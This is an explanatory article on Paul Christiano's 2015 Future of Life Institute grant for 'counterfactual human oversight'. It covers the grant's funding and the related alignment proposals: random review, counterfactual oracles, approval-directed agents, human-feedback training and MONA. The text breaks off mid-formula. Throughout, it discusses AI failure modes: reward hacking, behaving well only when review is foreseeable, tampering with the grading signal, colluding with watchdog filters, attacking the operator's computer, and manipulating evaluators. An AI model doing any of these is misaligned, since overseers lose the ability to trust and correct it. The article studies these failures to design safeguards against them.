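# Paul Christiano's 2015 Future of Life Institute grant on counterfactual human oversight

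## The 2015 grant and what it paid for

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, selected Paul Christiano for a $50,000 research grant. Christiano was then a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. His project, "Counterfactual Human Oversight", concerned AI systems that do what a person would have told them to do, without consulting that person every time. Christiano called the wider field AI control. Most researchers now call it AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. They use "AI control" more narrowly, for methods that limit the damage a misaligned system could do.

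### The problem

A system that pursues a goal on its own is useful because nobody has to watch it, but this also means that a mistake in the goal can go unnoticed for a long time. In reinforcement learning, a common way to build such systems, the designer writes a rule that turns what happens into a number, called the reward, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high total. Training depends only on the reward, so it will favour behaviour the designer never wanted if that behaviour scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, gives the example of an office cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot could score well by switching off its vision or by covering the mess with something it cannot see through.

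One remedy is to let a person's judgement guide the system. This person is called the overseer, and in later versions of Christiano's idea has machines to help. An overseer who approves every action can stop the robot before it throws away somebody's phone, but has to watch it the whole time it cleans. Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight and use the same robot to illustrate it. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor. The designer has a good test of behaviour, such as asking a human, but cannot use it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few answers and may do so badly.

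### The proposal

Christiano's summary of the project, on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), begins by comparing autonomous systems with what he calls meaningful human control. Autonomous systems need little human involvement but can be dangerous if their goal is wrong or incomplete. Under meaningful human control, the machine supplies capabilities and advice, and a human operator makes sure that each decision reflects what the operator wants. This is safer, but as the machine becomes more capable, the operator holds it back more and the arrangement costs more.

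He proposed to study something in between, in which the system's behaviour depends on what the operator would have done if involved, hence "counterfactual" in the title. If the cleaning robot finds an old phone next to a waste bin while under direct control, it stops and calls someone. Under Christiano's scheme it predicts what the operator would say, presumably "keep it", and acts on the prediction. In the version he had already sketched on his blog, a person actually reviews a small random share of the decisions.

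The summary describes two research problems. The first is harm from wrong predictions. A system that mispredicts its operator carries out an instruction that nobody gave, usually with nobody present to object, and a low average error rate is not enough if a single error can be disastrous. The second is the quality of the operator's judgement. Christiano wanted the operator to give meaningful oversight "in domains that are too complex for them to reason about unaided". If the operator would approve a harmful plan because it is too complicated to follow, even a perfect prediction of the operator's answer leads to the harmful plan. Solving one problem would not solve the other, and Christiano proposed to work on both "with the goal of designing concrete mechanisms". He did not commit to any particular experiment or paper in the summary, so his later work cannot be checked against a list of promised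 results.

### The funding round

The grant was part of a competition that grew out of a conference. FLI brought researchers together in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research, and FLI invited proposals for a first wave of about $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking project that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created, followed the applications closely. It concluded that FLI would have to turn away good proposals and added $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

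Open Philanthropy's contribution also let FLI fund projects shorter than three years. FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly, $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount every year, so any one-year or two-year project FLI accepted would leave part of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy also persuaded a number of applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

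FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. There were nearly 300 applicants according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and over 300 according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Applicants requested $105 million in total, according to the annual report, and the winners received roughly one-fifteenth of that.

FLI has published different totals for the round. In its announcement, it planned to award about $7 million. Its annual report for 2015 and its *2016 Annual Report* both give $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts printed in the 2015 report add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of these. FLI does not explain the differences. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution come to $7,186,000, so the higher figures may describe the money available rather than the sum of the awards. The $6.5 million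 could reflect grants that ended early or shrank, but that is a guess.

### The size of the award and who paid for it

Christiano's $50,000 award tied for fifth smallest of the 37, with Adrian Weller's project at Cambridge on AI agents that police other AI agents. The smallest, $20,000, went to Kaj Sotala's project on teaching human values to AI systems. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. The largest award for a single research project, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley. The median award was $125,000, but Bostrom's centre raised the mean to about $181,000.

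FLI had encouraged small budgets. In an email to applicants quoted by GiveWell, it predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and a significantly higher rate still for $100,000 projects. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the likely reward was small for the effort involved. It is not known whether the advice affected Christiano's budget.

For comparison, Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310 in the same round. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this to cover another year of work by a part-time researcher, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Looking back on the round a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. Many ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, which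 it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. By that measure, Christiano's whole award would have supported a student for less than a year.

It is also uncertain whether he received exactly $50,000. FLI lists the figure as the "amount recommended". Most of its payments in 2015 were first instalments, and further money depended on the project's success. Open Philanthropy reports that FLI issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and that some recipients found this made it harder to plan work and hire people. FLI's annual reports give its total research spending but do not break it down by team, so they confirm neither the amount Christiano received nor the date of the last payment.

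It is also impossible to say whose money paid for the project. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff. It did not name them, and it thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Open Philanthropy knew Christiano's work. Its *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) records an interview about AI risk that Nick Beckstead, one of its research analysts, held with him two months before the award. Its write-up of the round lists his project, with those of Russell and Owain Evans, among the successful proposals on how AI systems might learn what humans value. This does not show that its money paid for the project, and FLI credits the grants to Musk and Open Philanthropy together.

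### Work that acknowledges the grant

Most of Christiano's writing on the subject appeared on a blog. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he describes the posts as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems and states that an FLI grant supported them. This notice covers the whole blog, including posts from before the award, so it doesn't identify which posts the grant paid for. Citations of the grant's number, 2015-143898, are better evidence because they link the grant to particular pieces of work. Christiano cites the number in his post on ALBA, a proposal for training a series of AI systems in which each helps to oversee the next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also cites it.

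The main dates are these:

- December 2014: Christiano publishes *Approval-directed agents*, about an agent that takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest. This came before the award.
- By early 2015: he publishes *Human in counterfactual loop*, which sets out the idea behind the grant proposal. This also came before the award.
- 1 July 2015: FLI announces the grants. It expected most projects to start by September.
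- February 2016: he publishes the ALBA post, which cites the grant by number.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears and cites the same number.
- January 2017: he presents the approach behind ALBA in a set of slides that FLI hosts.

Christiano had worked out the central idea of his grant proposal in public before FLI chose it, as is common for research grants. Of the three research proposals for which this period of his work is known, only ALBA came after the money arrived, so the grant can't be credited with the other two.

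*Concrete Problems* had six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and acknowledges the grant only as support for Christiano. Amodei and colleagues add that he did a minority of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, a research organisation that also housed two other FLI grantees. The grant therefore paid for part, probably most, of one author's time on the paper. The section on scalable oversight addresses a problem close to the one in Christiano's proposal, but the acknowledgement does not specify who wrote which parts.

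FLI's own accounts of the output give little detail. In its 2016 report, FLI says only that Christiano "considered how we can supervise increasingly powerful AIs". The report also lists the grantees' publications for the year but credits none to him. The list omits *Concrete Problems*, which acknowledges the grant, even though it includes other working papers that no journal or conference had published. It also leaves out blog posts, so a reader who judged the project by this list would conclude that it had produced nothing.

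Davey (2016) gives a fuller description in *Supervising AI Growth*, part of FLI's series of articles on its grantees. By October 2016 Christiano was concentrating on the second problem in his proposal, how people can judge decisions they do not fully understand. He told Davey that an evaluator could spend hours on a decision the machine had made in a second, so people should save their attention for the decisions they would learn most from. He said this would not be enough once machines surpassed people at nearly everything, and suggested that evaluators use AI systems to help assess more capable ones. He was working on an "end-to-end description" of such a training process and on the technical problems it raised. In slides, Christiano (2017) outlines the process and notes that it leaves many problems to solve. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find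 better decisions, and the cycle repeats.

### From Berkeley to OpenAI

Christiano's move to OpenAI overlapped with the project. The acknowledgement in *Concrete Problems* shows that he had done some work there by June 2016, while still giving Berkeley as his affiliation, and Davey still described him as a PhD student that October. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another organisation that studies AI risk, called him an OpenAI researcher in its March 2017 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished. Filan (2021), a podcast host who interviewed him, dates his PhD in learning theory to 2017 and places his alignment research at OpenAI after it, but the earlier sources suggest a more gradual change. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

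Neither Christiano nor either funder appears to have said publicly what the $50,000 changed. Open Philanthropy came closest in its review of the whole round. It thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and that these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the money. It also read the first-year reports of the eight or so projects that had depended on its own contribution, and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It avoided naming projects so as not to damage reputations unfairly, so it is unclear whether Christiano's was in either group. His earlier posts suggest that he would have continued working on the subject in some form. It is harder to guess how much less time he would have had for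 it, since a PhD student in theoretical computer science is not ordinarily paid to write about the oversight of future machines.

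## Counterfactual oversight: reviewing a random few of a machine's decisions

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the blog post behind the grant proposal, Christiano imagines a system that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or fights a war, and lists the kinds of supervision it could have:

- Fully autonomous: the system runs without human supervision.
- Human in the loop: the system does what a person tells it to do.
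- Human on the loop: a person watches the system and can override it.
- Human in the counterfactual loop: the system consults a person very rarely and at random. Every time it acts, it does what it thinks the person would have told it to do.

Christiano himself added only the last of these. The trading system shows why he wanted a person involved. A simple rule, such as buying anything whose price should be higher tomorrow, will sometimes fail because the asset is frozen or the purchase is illegal or politically awkward. A person would notice, but no designer can list every such case in advance. But a person who has to approve each trade slows the system to human speed. If the system predicts the person's answer instead, one overseer can cover many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. Christiano adds that the overseer could be a group, or in the extreme case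 a whole democracy, because the answers can arrive long after the decisions.

### How the loop works

Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. It sends the case and its context to the overseer only if the coin comes up heads, and the overseer may reply long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the overseer would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. It learns to predict better from the overseer's actual answers.

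The coin also means that the system only has to predict what the overseer will say, given that the coin came up heads. Any useful predictor can make this kind of conditional prediction, provided it can't foresee the coin. It doesn't require reasoning about an imaginary world, as the word "counterfactual" might suggest.

Christiano gives two reasons why the chance of review can't fall to zero. First, an overseer who steps in only once a century may forget how to do the job. Preventing this takes little review, since one person could stay in practice by checking a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the system needs examples to learn from, and how many depends on what other information it has about people. A sophisticated system can infer from a request for care with some boxes that the person would object to dropping them, without needing examples of dropped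 boxes. A weak system may be able to learn this only from regular human feedback, although many similar systems can share that feedback.

Christiano traces any failure of a system with a strong predictor to either a rare prediction mistake or a mistake the overseer would have made too. Such a system may even do better than a person in the loop, because it predicts what the overseer would decide after long thought. A system with a weak predictor will make errors that a human overseer would have caught, but it makes them because it predicts the overseer's wishes wrongly, not because it has competing preferences of its own. This makes the errors easier to diagnose, though they may do just as much damage.

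To decide when to trust the machine, he proposed recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and testing whether an AI system or a person acting under pressure better predicts their conclusion. He thought that an autonomous weapon that passed this test would answer the most common human-rights objections to such weapons, but not his own worry that they could make killing much cheaper and less risky.

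### What random review guarantees

Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that this odd-looking arrangement is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Developers normally collect these examples, train the system, and then deploy it. But the world may change after the examples are collected, or they may contain a coincidence that does not hold elsewhere. To guard against both problems, developers can keep collecting examples after deployment and make them as similar as possible to the cases the system will meet.

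Counterfactual oversight takes both precautions as far as they will go. Any live case can become a training example, and the choice comes after the system has already made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases people will label, the labelled cases do not differ systematically from the rest. Write L for the harm that a decision does. Because the coin is independent of L,

E[L | reviewed] = E[L],

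so the average harm among reviewed decisions is, in expectation, the average harm among all decisions. A system that could foresee the coin would break this equality, since it could behave well only when someone was going to look. Christiano thought the full scheme was overkill for most purposes, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their examples. He wanted to know whether supervised learning could, in principle, still control very powerful systems. He had previously expected that training with people involved could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour for such systems, and this argument largely changed his mind.

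An example with invented numbers shows how much the guarantee covers. Suppose a trading system makes a million decisions a day and people review 0.001% of them, which is ten a day. If 5% of its decisions are faulty, a reviewer sees a faulty one about every two days, and the system soon has examples to learn from. If only one decision in 10,000 is faulty, the system makes 100 faulty decisions a day, but a reviewer sees one about every 1,000 days, by which time the system has made about 100,000.

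The equality holds throughout. If each fault costs a dollar, the loss over those 1,000 days is about $100,000 spread over a billion decisions, which is no cause for concern. If a single fault can bankrupt the firm, the firm will probably fail on the first day, when the chance that a reviewer sees any of the 100 faults is about 0.1%. Even at a 1% review rate, people would have to review 10,000 decisions a day and would see only one of the 100 faults on an average day, after the trade had gone through.

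Reviews that find no faults are also weak evidence. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 reviews in a row without a fault, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. A strong predictor might still avoid the rare fault because it already understands what people would object to, but the random reviews could not confirm this in time.

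Christiano described both parts of this limit in later posts. *Learning with catastrophes* (May 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano suggested adding a judge who can assess situations that have not happened, and a second AI system that searches for situations in which the first system would fail. This can find a disaster in simulation, but only if the search is good enough, and he did not think the approach would work on its own.

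*Low stakes alignment* describes the opposite case, where no small number of decisions matters much and it is enough to keep retraining on live decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, of order ρk√T. The loss per decision shrinks as T grows, but the bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The proof of such a bound applies to a simpler class of learning problems, and he gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety. If people cannot understand what the systems are doing, things can get worse through many small steps, none of which looks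 alarming to a reviewer.

### Counterfactual oracles

A similar idea appeared in work on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, for instance by persuading someone to release it or by making a forecast that comes true because people believe it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed hiding a small random share of the answers from everyone, which it called erasure. An automated system later compares each hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read.

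The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't increase the reward, because the reward is 0 whenever someone reads the answer.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody heard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In the simulation, publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but not when people did. For that company, a published forecast of 10.5 would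 have been correct, because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the method suits only questions whose answers will become known during an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the machine's answer stays hidden.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, connected counterfactual oracles with Christiano's proposal in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Dai pointed out that an erasure is a case chosen for training. On his account, counterfactual oversight uses a counterfactual oracle to predict a person, and the predictions then guide a larger system. He reduced the design to supervised training, online learning (the system never stops learning) and random selection of the training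 cases. He added a condition that people often take for granted, that the system's answer must stay hidden until someone has produced the label independently. Christiano's post does not impose this condition. An overseer who replies long after a decision may already have seen its results, so anyone who built the system would have to add a way to keep the answer hidden.

Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe. Apart from the period in which a system is still adjusting to new conditions and may perform very badly, he listed four remaining problems:

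- The oracle might come to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will one day change its training signal, and so give answers that suit them.
- It might predict that a hostile government or AI system will take control of its training signal in the real world, and give answers that benefit this future controller.
- If it cannot predict something exactly, its approximation might be unsafe. An attempt to imitate a person could produce something like a person with inhuman values.
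- Training might produce a system that pursues some goal other than accurate prediction in the current case. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment.

The problem of approximation is most relevant to Christiano's scheme, which depends on predicting a person. The two problems involving an outside controller are more speculative, because they arise only if the oracle reasons about its own situation and gives weight to unlikely possibilities.

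Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that Dai's account assumed too much, because a physical system computes the grade and the oracle's output could affect it. Turner thought that even if people made the grader hard to hack, they would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, does not optimise for tampering with the grade. If the trained system tampered anyway, he argued, this would be a failure of inner alignment, the same kind of failure as the system copying itself to another computer.

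Dai at first took this to mean that solving inner alignment would fully answer Turner, but he changed his mind because a system whose real goal is to make its answer match the label could still try to change the label. Training would have to produce a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it has some, which seemed to him a rather unnatural kind of agent. Christiano's reply therefore identifies the source of the danger correctly but does not remove it. Christiano had conceded something similar in the original post, writing that every form of oversight needs the system to "go along with it" and that the counterfactual loop does not fundamentally change this.

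### From random review to human feedback

Two papers that Christiano co-wrote brought the problem of sparse oversight to a much larger audience. One of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues, used "scalable oversight" mainly to mean coping with limited access to the true objective. It framed the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to do well on all of them. A robot that cleans an office might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort. Researchers have since widened the term "scalable oversight" to cover work that is too hard for people to judge unaided.

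They considered showing the agent its reward at random, as in Christiano's loop, and suggested a first experiment with rewards on a random 10% of episodes. They found it more interesting to let the agent request the rewards it would learn most from. They credit much of this discussion in a footnote to an informal essay on Christiano's blog, and list the blog among the paper's inspirations in their related work section, but they don't mention the counterfactual loop by name.

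A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that an agent could learn from very little human judgement. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to give each clip a score r such that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

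exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The agent then trained by trial and error on the predicted scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. With 900 comparisons, a person took less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

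Like the counterfactual loop, this method asks for human answers only rarely and uses a prediction of human judgement to guide everything else. It lacks the loop's guarantee because Christiano and colleagues did not choose the clips at random. They trained three reward predictors and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. A mistake that all three shared would cause no disagreement, so people would be unlikely to see it. The researchers also asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, which gave early behaviour more weight. They called their selection method crude and reported that it led to worse performance than random choice on some tasks.

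Another of their experiments supports Christiano's case for continuous review. A program that knew the game's true reward made the comparisons in place of people. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The paper cites *Concrete Problems* but not the blog, and its acknowledgements do not mention the FLI grant. Its method follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and others on learning from preferences, so it may not have come from the counterfactual loop, despite the resemblance.

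Training from human comparisons has since become a standard way to shape language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, as Christiano and colleagues did, that developers train a reward model to stand in for human raters because human ratings are costly and slow. From 2025, researchers also increasingly used rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that another AI system applies to each answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where a computer cannot check the answer. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and coding, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training that rewards answers for passing such a check, with no person judging each one. None of these methods requires people to review an unpredictable sample of live decisions. Researchers still study how to choose the most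 informative comparisons for people to make, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several recent papers on the subject.

Random samples of real use matter more today in testing than in training. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* tests a model before release by taking recent conversations with an older model, removing its replies and having the new model answer instead. OpenAI then uses the rate of bad answers to forecast the rate after release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that models may recognise hand-written tests as tests. Real conversations are harder to recognise as tests, which helps to meet Christiano's condition that the system should not know when someone is checking. Ordinary conversations would still almost never reveal some rare failures, so *Predicting LLM safety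 before release by simulating deployment* recommends deliberate stress tests for them.

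## Approval-directed agents: taking the action a human would rate highest

An approval-directed agent relies on predicting its overseer, as the counterfactual loop does, but it predicts a rating for each possible action instead of an instruction. Christiano's 2014 post on the idea, copied to the explanatory website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, uses two characters, an AI agent named Arthur and a human overseer named Hugh.

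### The rule

Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length. If R(a) is that rating for action a, Arthur takes the action that maximises

E[R(a)],

where the expectation reflects what Arthur knows. Hugh rates the action, not what later comes of it. A goal-directed chess program plays whatever move is most likely to win, even if no person can see why. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best. Since a move has to look good to both of them, the weaker player of the two limits how well Arthur plays.

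Like the overseer in the counterfactual loop, Hugh still gains from this arrangement because his ratings are mostly hypothetical. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and he can rate smaller decisions. If he rates each choice about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move, the resulting program could play much better than he does.

### The claimed advantages

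Designers of a goal-directed agent have to get its goal right, because an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. The same is true of mistakes in how it handles probability or makes decisions. Arthur has no such goal to protect. If Hugh would approve of changing Arthur's reasoning, or of replacing himself with a better overseer, Arthur makes the change.

Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail more mildly than goal-directed ones. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions after only a glance, Arthur would do careless work, which people would soon notice unless Hugh had also approved of hiding it. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users to achieve it.

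About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano applied the rule to an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the example, an agent considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. An approval-directed agent needs little intelligence to predict that the user would object. It also shuts down when told to if the user would rate that action highest, even when it expects to be more useful running.

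In the same post, Christiano argues that rating actions demands much less of people than rating outcomes. A person judging a whole possible future might first have to decide what kind of society people should want, but they can judge an action well enough to guide the agent if they know only what the agent knows. Christiano imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence, not which box actually does. Even this could be very hard if the agent knows far more than any person.

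### Christiano's own worries

Christiano ended the 2014 post with three main concerns:

- An approval-directed agent might be less useful than a goal-directed one unless its overseer is extremely powerful.
- People might be unable to define approval through examples alone, without concepts that they and the machine already share.
- It might be unrealistic to build an intelligent approval-directed agent that does not pursue goals internally.

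Christiano was cautiously optimistic about the first two and thought the third was probably the most important. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide what to calculate and what to look up, and it might make these decisions in pursuit of accurate prediction. Christiano suggested that Arthur choose its internal steps by approval as well. This could also protect Hugh from his own mistakes. An agent that maximises Hugh's rating might search for harmful actions that he would rate highly because he misunderstands them. If Hugh's approval also governed the search, Arthur would not look for such actions, because Hugh would disapprove of looking.

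The agent can't choose every operation this way. A computer moves data from one register to another because the next instruction requires it, and working out whether Hugh would approve would itself involve moving data. At some level the agent has to follow rules from its programmers or its training.

Christiano at first doubted that a search that judges candidate agents only by their behaviour could produce approval-directed agents, because the winner might do well in tests for reasons other than human approval. He later decided that it probably could, and made agents produced this way his priority. Such a search resembles how developers train neural networks, so his third worry applies to the systems they build.

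### The bridge: how to rate under uncertainty

The rule also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else. If the only alternative is to wait, the expected ratings are

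crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Arthur crosses the bridge because Hugh's ratings penalize a collapse no more than a wasted wait, even though Hugh would never knowingly have sent Arthur onto a weak bridge.

One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to rate the action that was best on the information Arthur had. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. The other is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is, with a very bad rating for a wrong crossing and a small penalty for too much caution. As an illustration, let a needless wait earn 0.995 instead of 0:

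waiting: 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995.

Waiting now beats crossing, which still scores 0.99. With these figures, Arthur will wait only if a needless wait is rated above about 0.99, so a modest penalty for caution, such as a rating of 0.95, would make Arthur cross. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies. Both are easier to apply if Hugh understands what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering.

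### A version that people could build

Hugh's hypothetical ratings do not amount to a training procedure. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later post by Christiano, describes one with two learning systems, A and B:

1. A proposes an action.
2. Usually the system just carries it out. Occasionally, at random, it first shows the proposal to B.
3. If B accepts the proposal, the action goes ahead and B scores 0. Otherwise B challenges it.
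4. After a challenge, a human operator examines the proposal with as many AI assistants as she needs. The assistants follow the same procedure, except that B can challenge everything they do.
5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for another.

If B assigns probability p to the operator upholding a challenge, its expected score for challenging is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it gains by challenging only when p is above one half. A receives a score only after a challenge, so A's training does not discourage any kind of flaw that B consistently misses.

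Christiano stressed that people could write this code immediately, which was unusual for a proposal meant for very capable systems, although he expected it to perform poorly at first. He would consider the approach successful if approval-directed agents could do any task that other AI systems could, in a way the operator would want and at not much greater cost. For example, if developers could train a system to design a rocket because rockets helped it make paperclips, they should also be able to get a rocket from an approval-directed agent without unwanted side effects.

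Christiano named three requirements. Explicability means that AI systems are nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and that the explanations are rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. This is demanding. It is much easier, for example, to train a drone by trial and error to fly well than to make it explain a particular motor adjustment. Efficacy means that an operator with AI assistants can judge a proposal as if she were as intelligent as they are. Soundness means that the agent cannot learn to defeat the evaluation, for instance by finding a useless action that nobody can fault, or one that harms the operator's judgement as soon as she looks at it.

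An earlier version had already run into a problem with soundness. It used "watchdogs", slightly less intelligent programs that filtered the output of A and B before the operator saw it. Christiano withdrew them because A and B might communicate with the filter without anyone noticing, so its lower intelligence was no guarantee. He wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

B's challenges give some protection, because B or another assistant can point out A's attempts to deceive the operator. But the assistants can't help if A's proposal threatens the operator, or attacks her computer so that it registers approval before she has consulted anyone. Operators could learn from failed attacks and repair the weaknesses, but only where they could tolerate some failures.

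### Yudkowsky's objection

In another Arbital post, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate their users and systems that learn what their users want done next. He called them all "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. He argued that such agents can get a lot wrong about people and still be safe, since even a very rough model of people predicts that they do not want to be killed. An agent with a roughly correct model would also ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, so people could correct its other mistakes. Christiano compared the right interpretation of human preferences to a point surrounded by a huge crater of good enough ones, so designers do not have to hit the point exactly.

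Yudkowsky objected, by Christiano's account, that a system that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are. If the system's idea of utility, or of how to reason about it, differed from theirs, it might predict that they would approve of an irreversible action, even one that killed them, because that action scored highest on its mistaken measure.

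Christiano objected that such a prediction would be wrong and would look absurd to a person. The disagreement was therefore about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. He allowed that it might look absurd only because people are good at predicting other people, but he thought a machine could easily learn that people do not generally endorse actions that lead to their deaths.

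Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, replied that Christiano's argument holds for an agent that samples from the kinds of actions people take, but that an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may choose one far outside that range. This seems the harder objection to answer, because it applies even if the predictor makes only occasional mistakes. For example, if the predictor wildly overrated one action in a million, a random check would almost never reveal the problem, but an agent that compared ten million actions would find about ten of these errors and would probably choose one of them. Christiano's suggestion of making the search itself approval-directed would help, but nobody knows how to do it.

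Researchers still disagree about whether the idea can be made to work. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, takes up an argument that the alignment researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to get a good evaluation from a person in the future has a reason to manipulate that person. If the person evaluates the plan now, before it is carried out, a plan to brainwash them scores badly. Byrnes finds this promising but describes two unsolved problems. No person could check the billions of plans an agent might consider, so a learned model has to evaluate them instead, and its judgments may diverge from the person's. The agent also can't use an idea its overseer doesn't understand, which is a serious handicap if its job is to invent new technology. Byrnes rejects Christiano's own solution, iterated amplification, and offers no replacement.

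### MONA: approval in place of planning

Google DeepMind tested a related idea in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method was meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking in cases where nobody can recognise the hack. In such a hack, an early action that earns little by itself makes a later, undeserved reward possible. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that MONA's approval signal draws on Christiano's proposals for approval-directed agents. The paper cites his 2014 post, so it draws on work he published before the FLI grant.

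Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the action taken there, r the reward and T the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses aᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T)],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises

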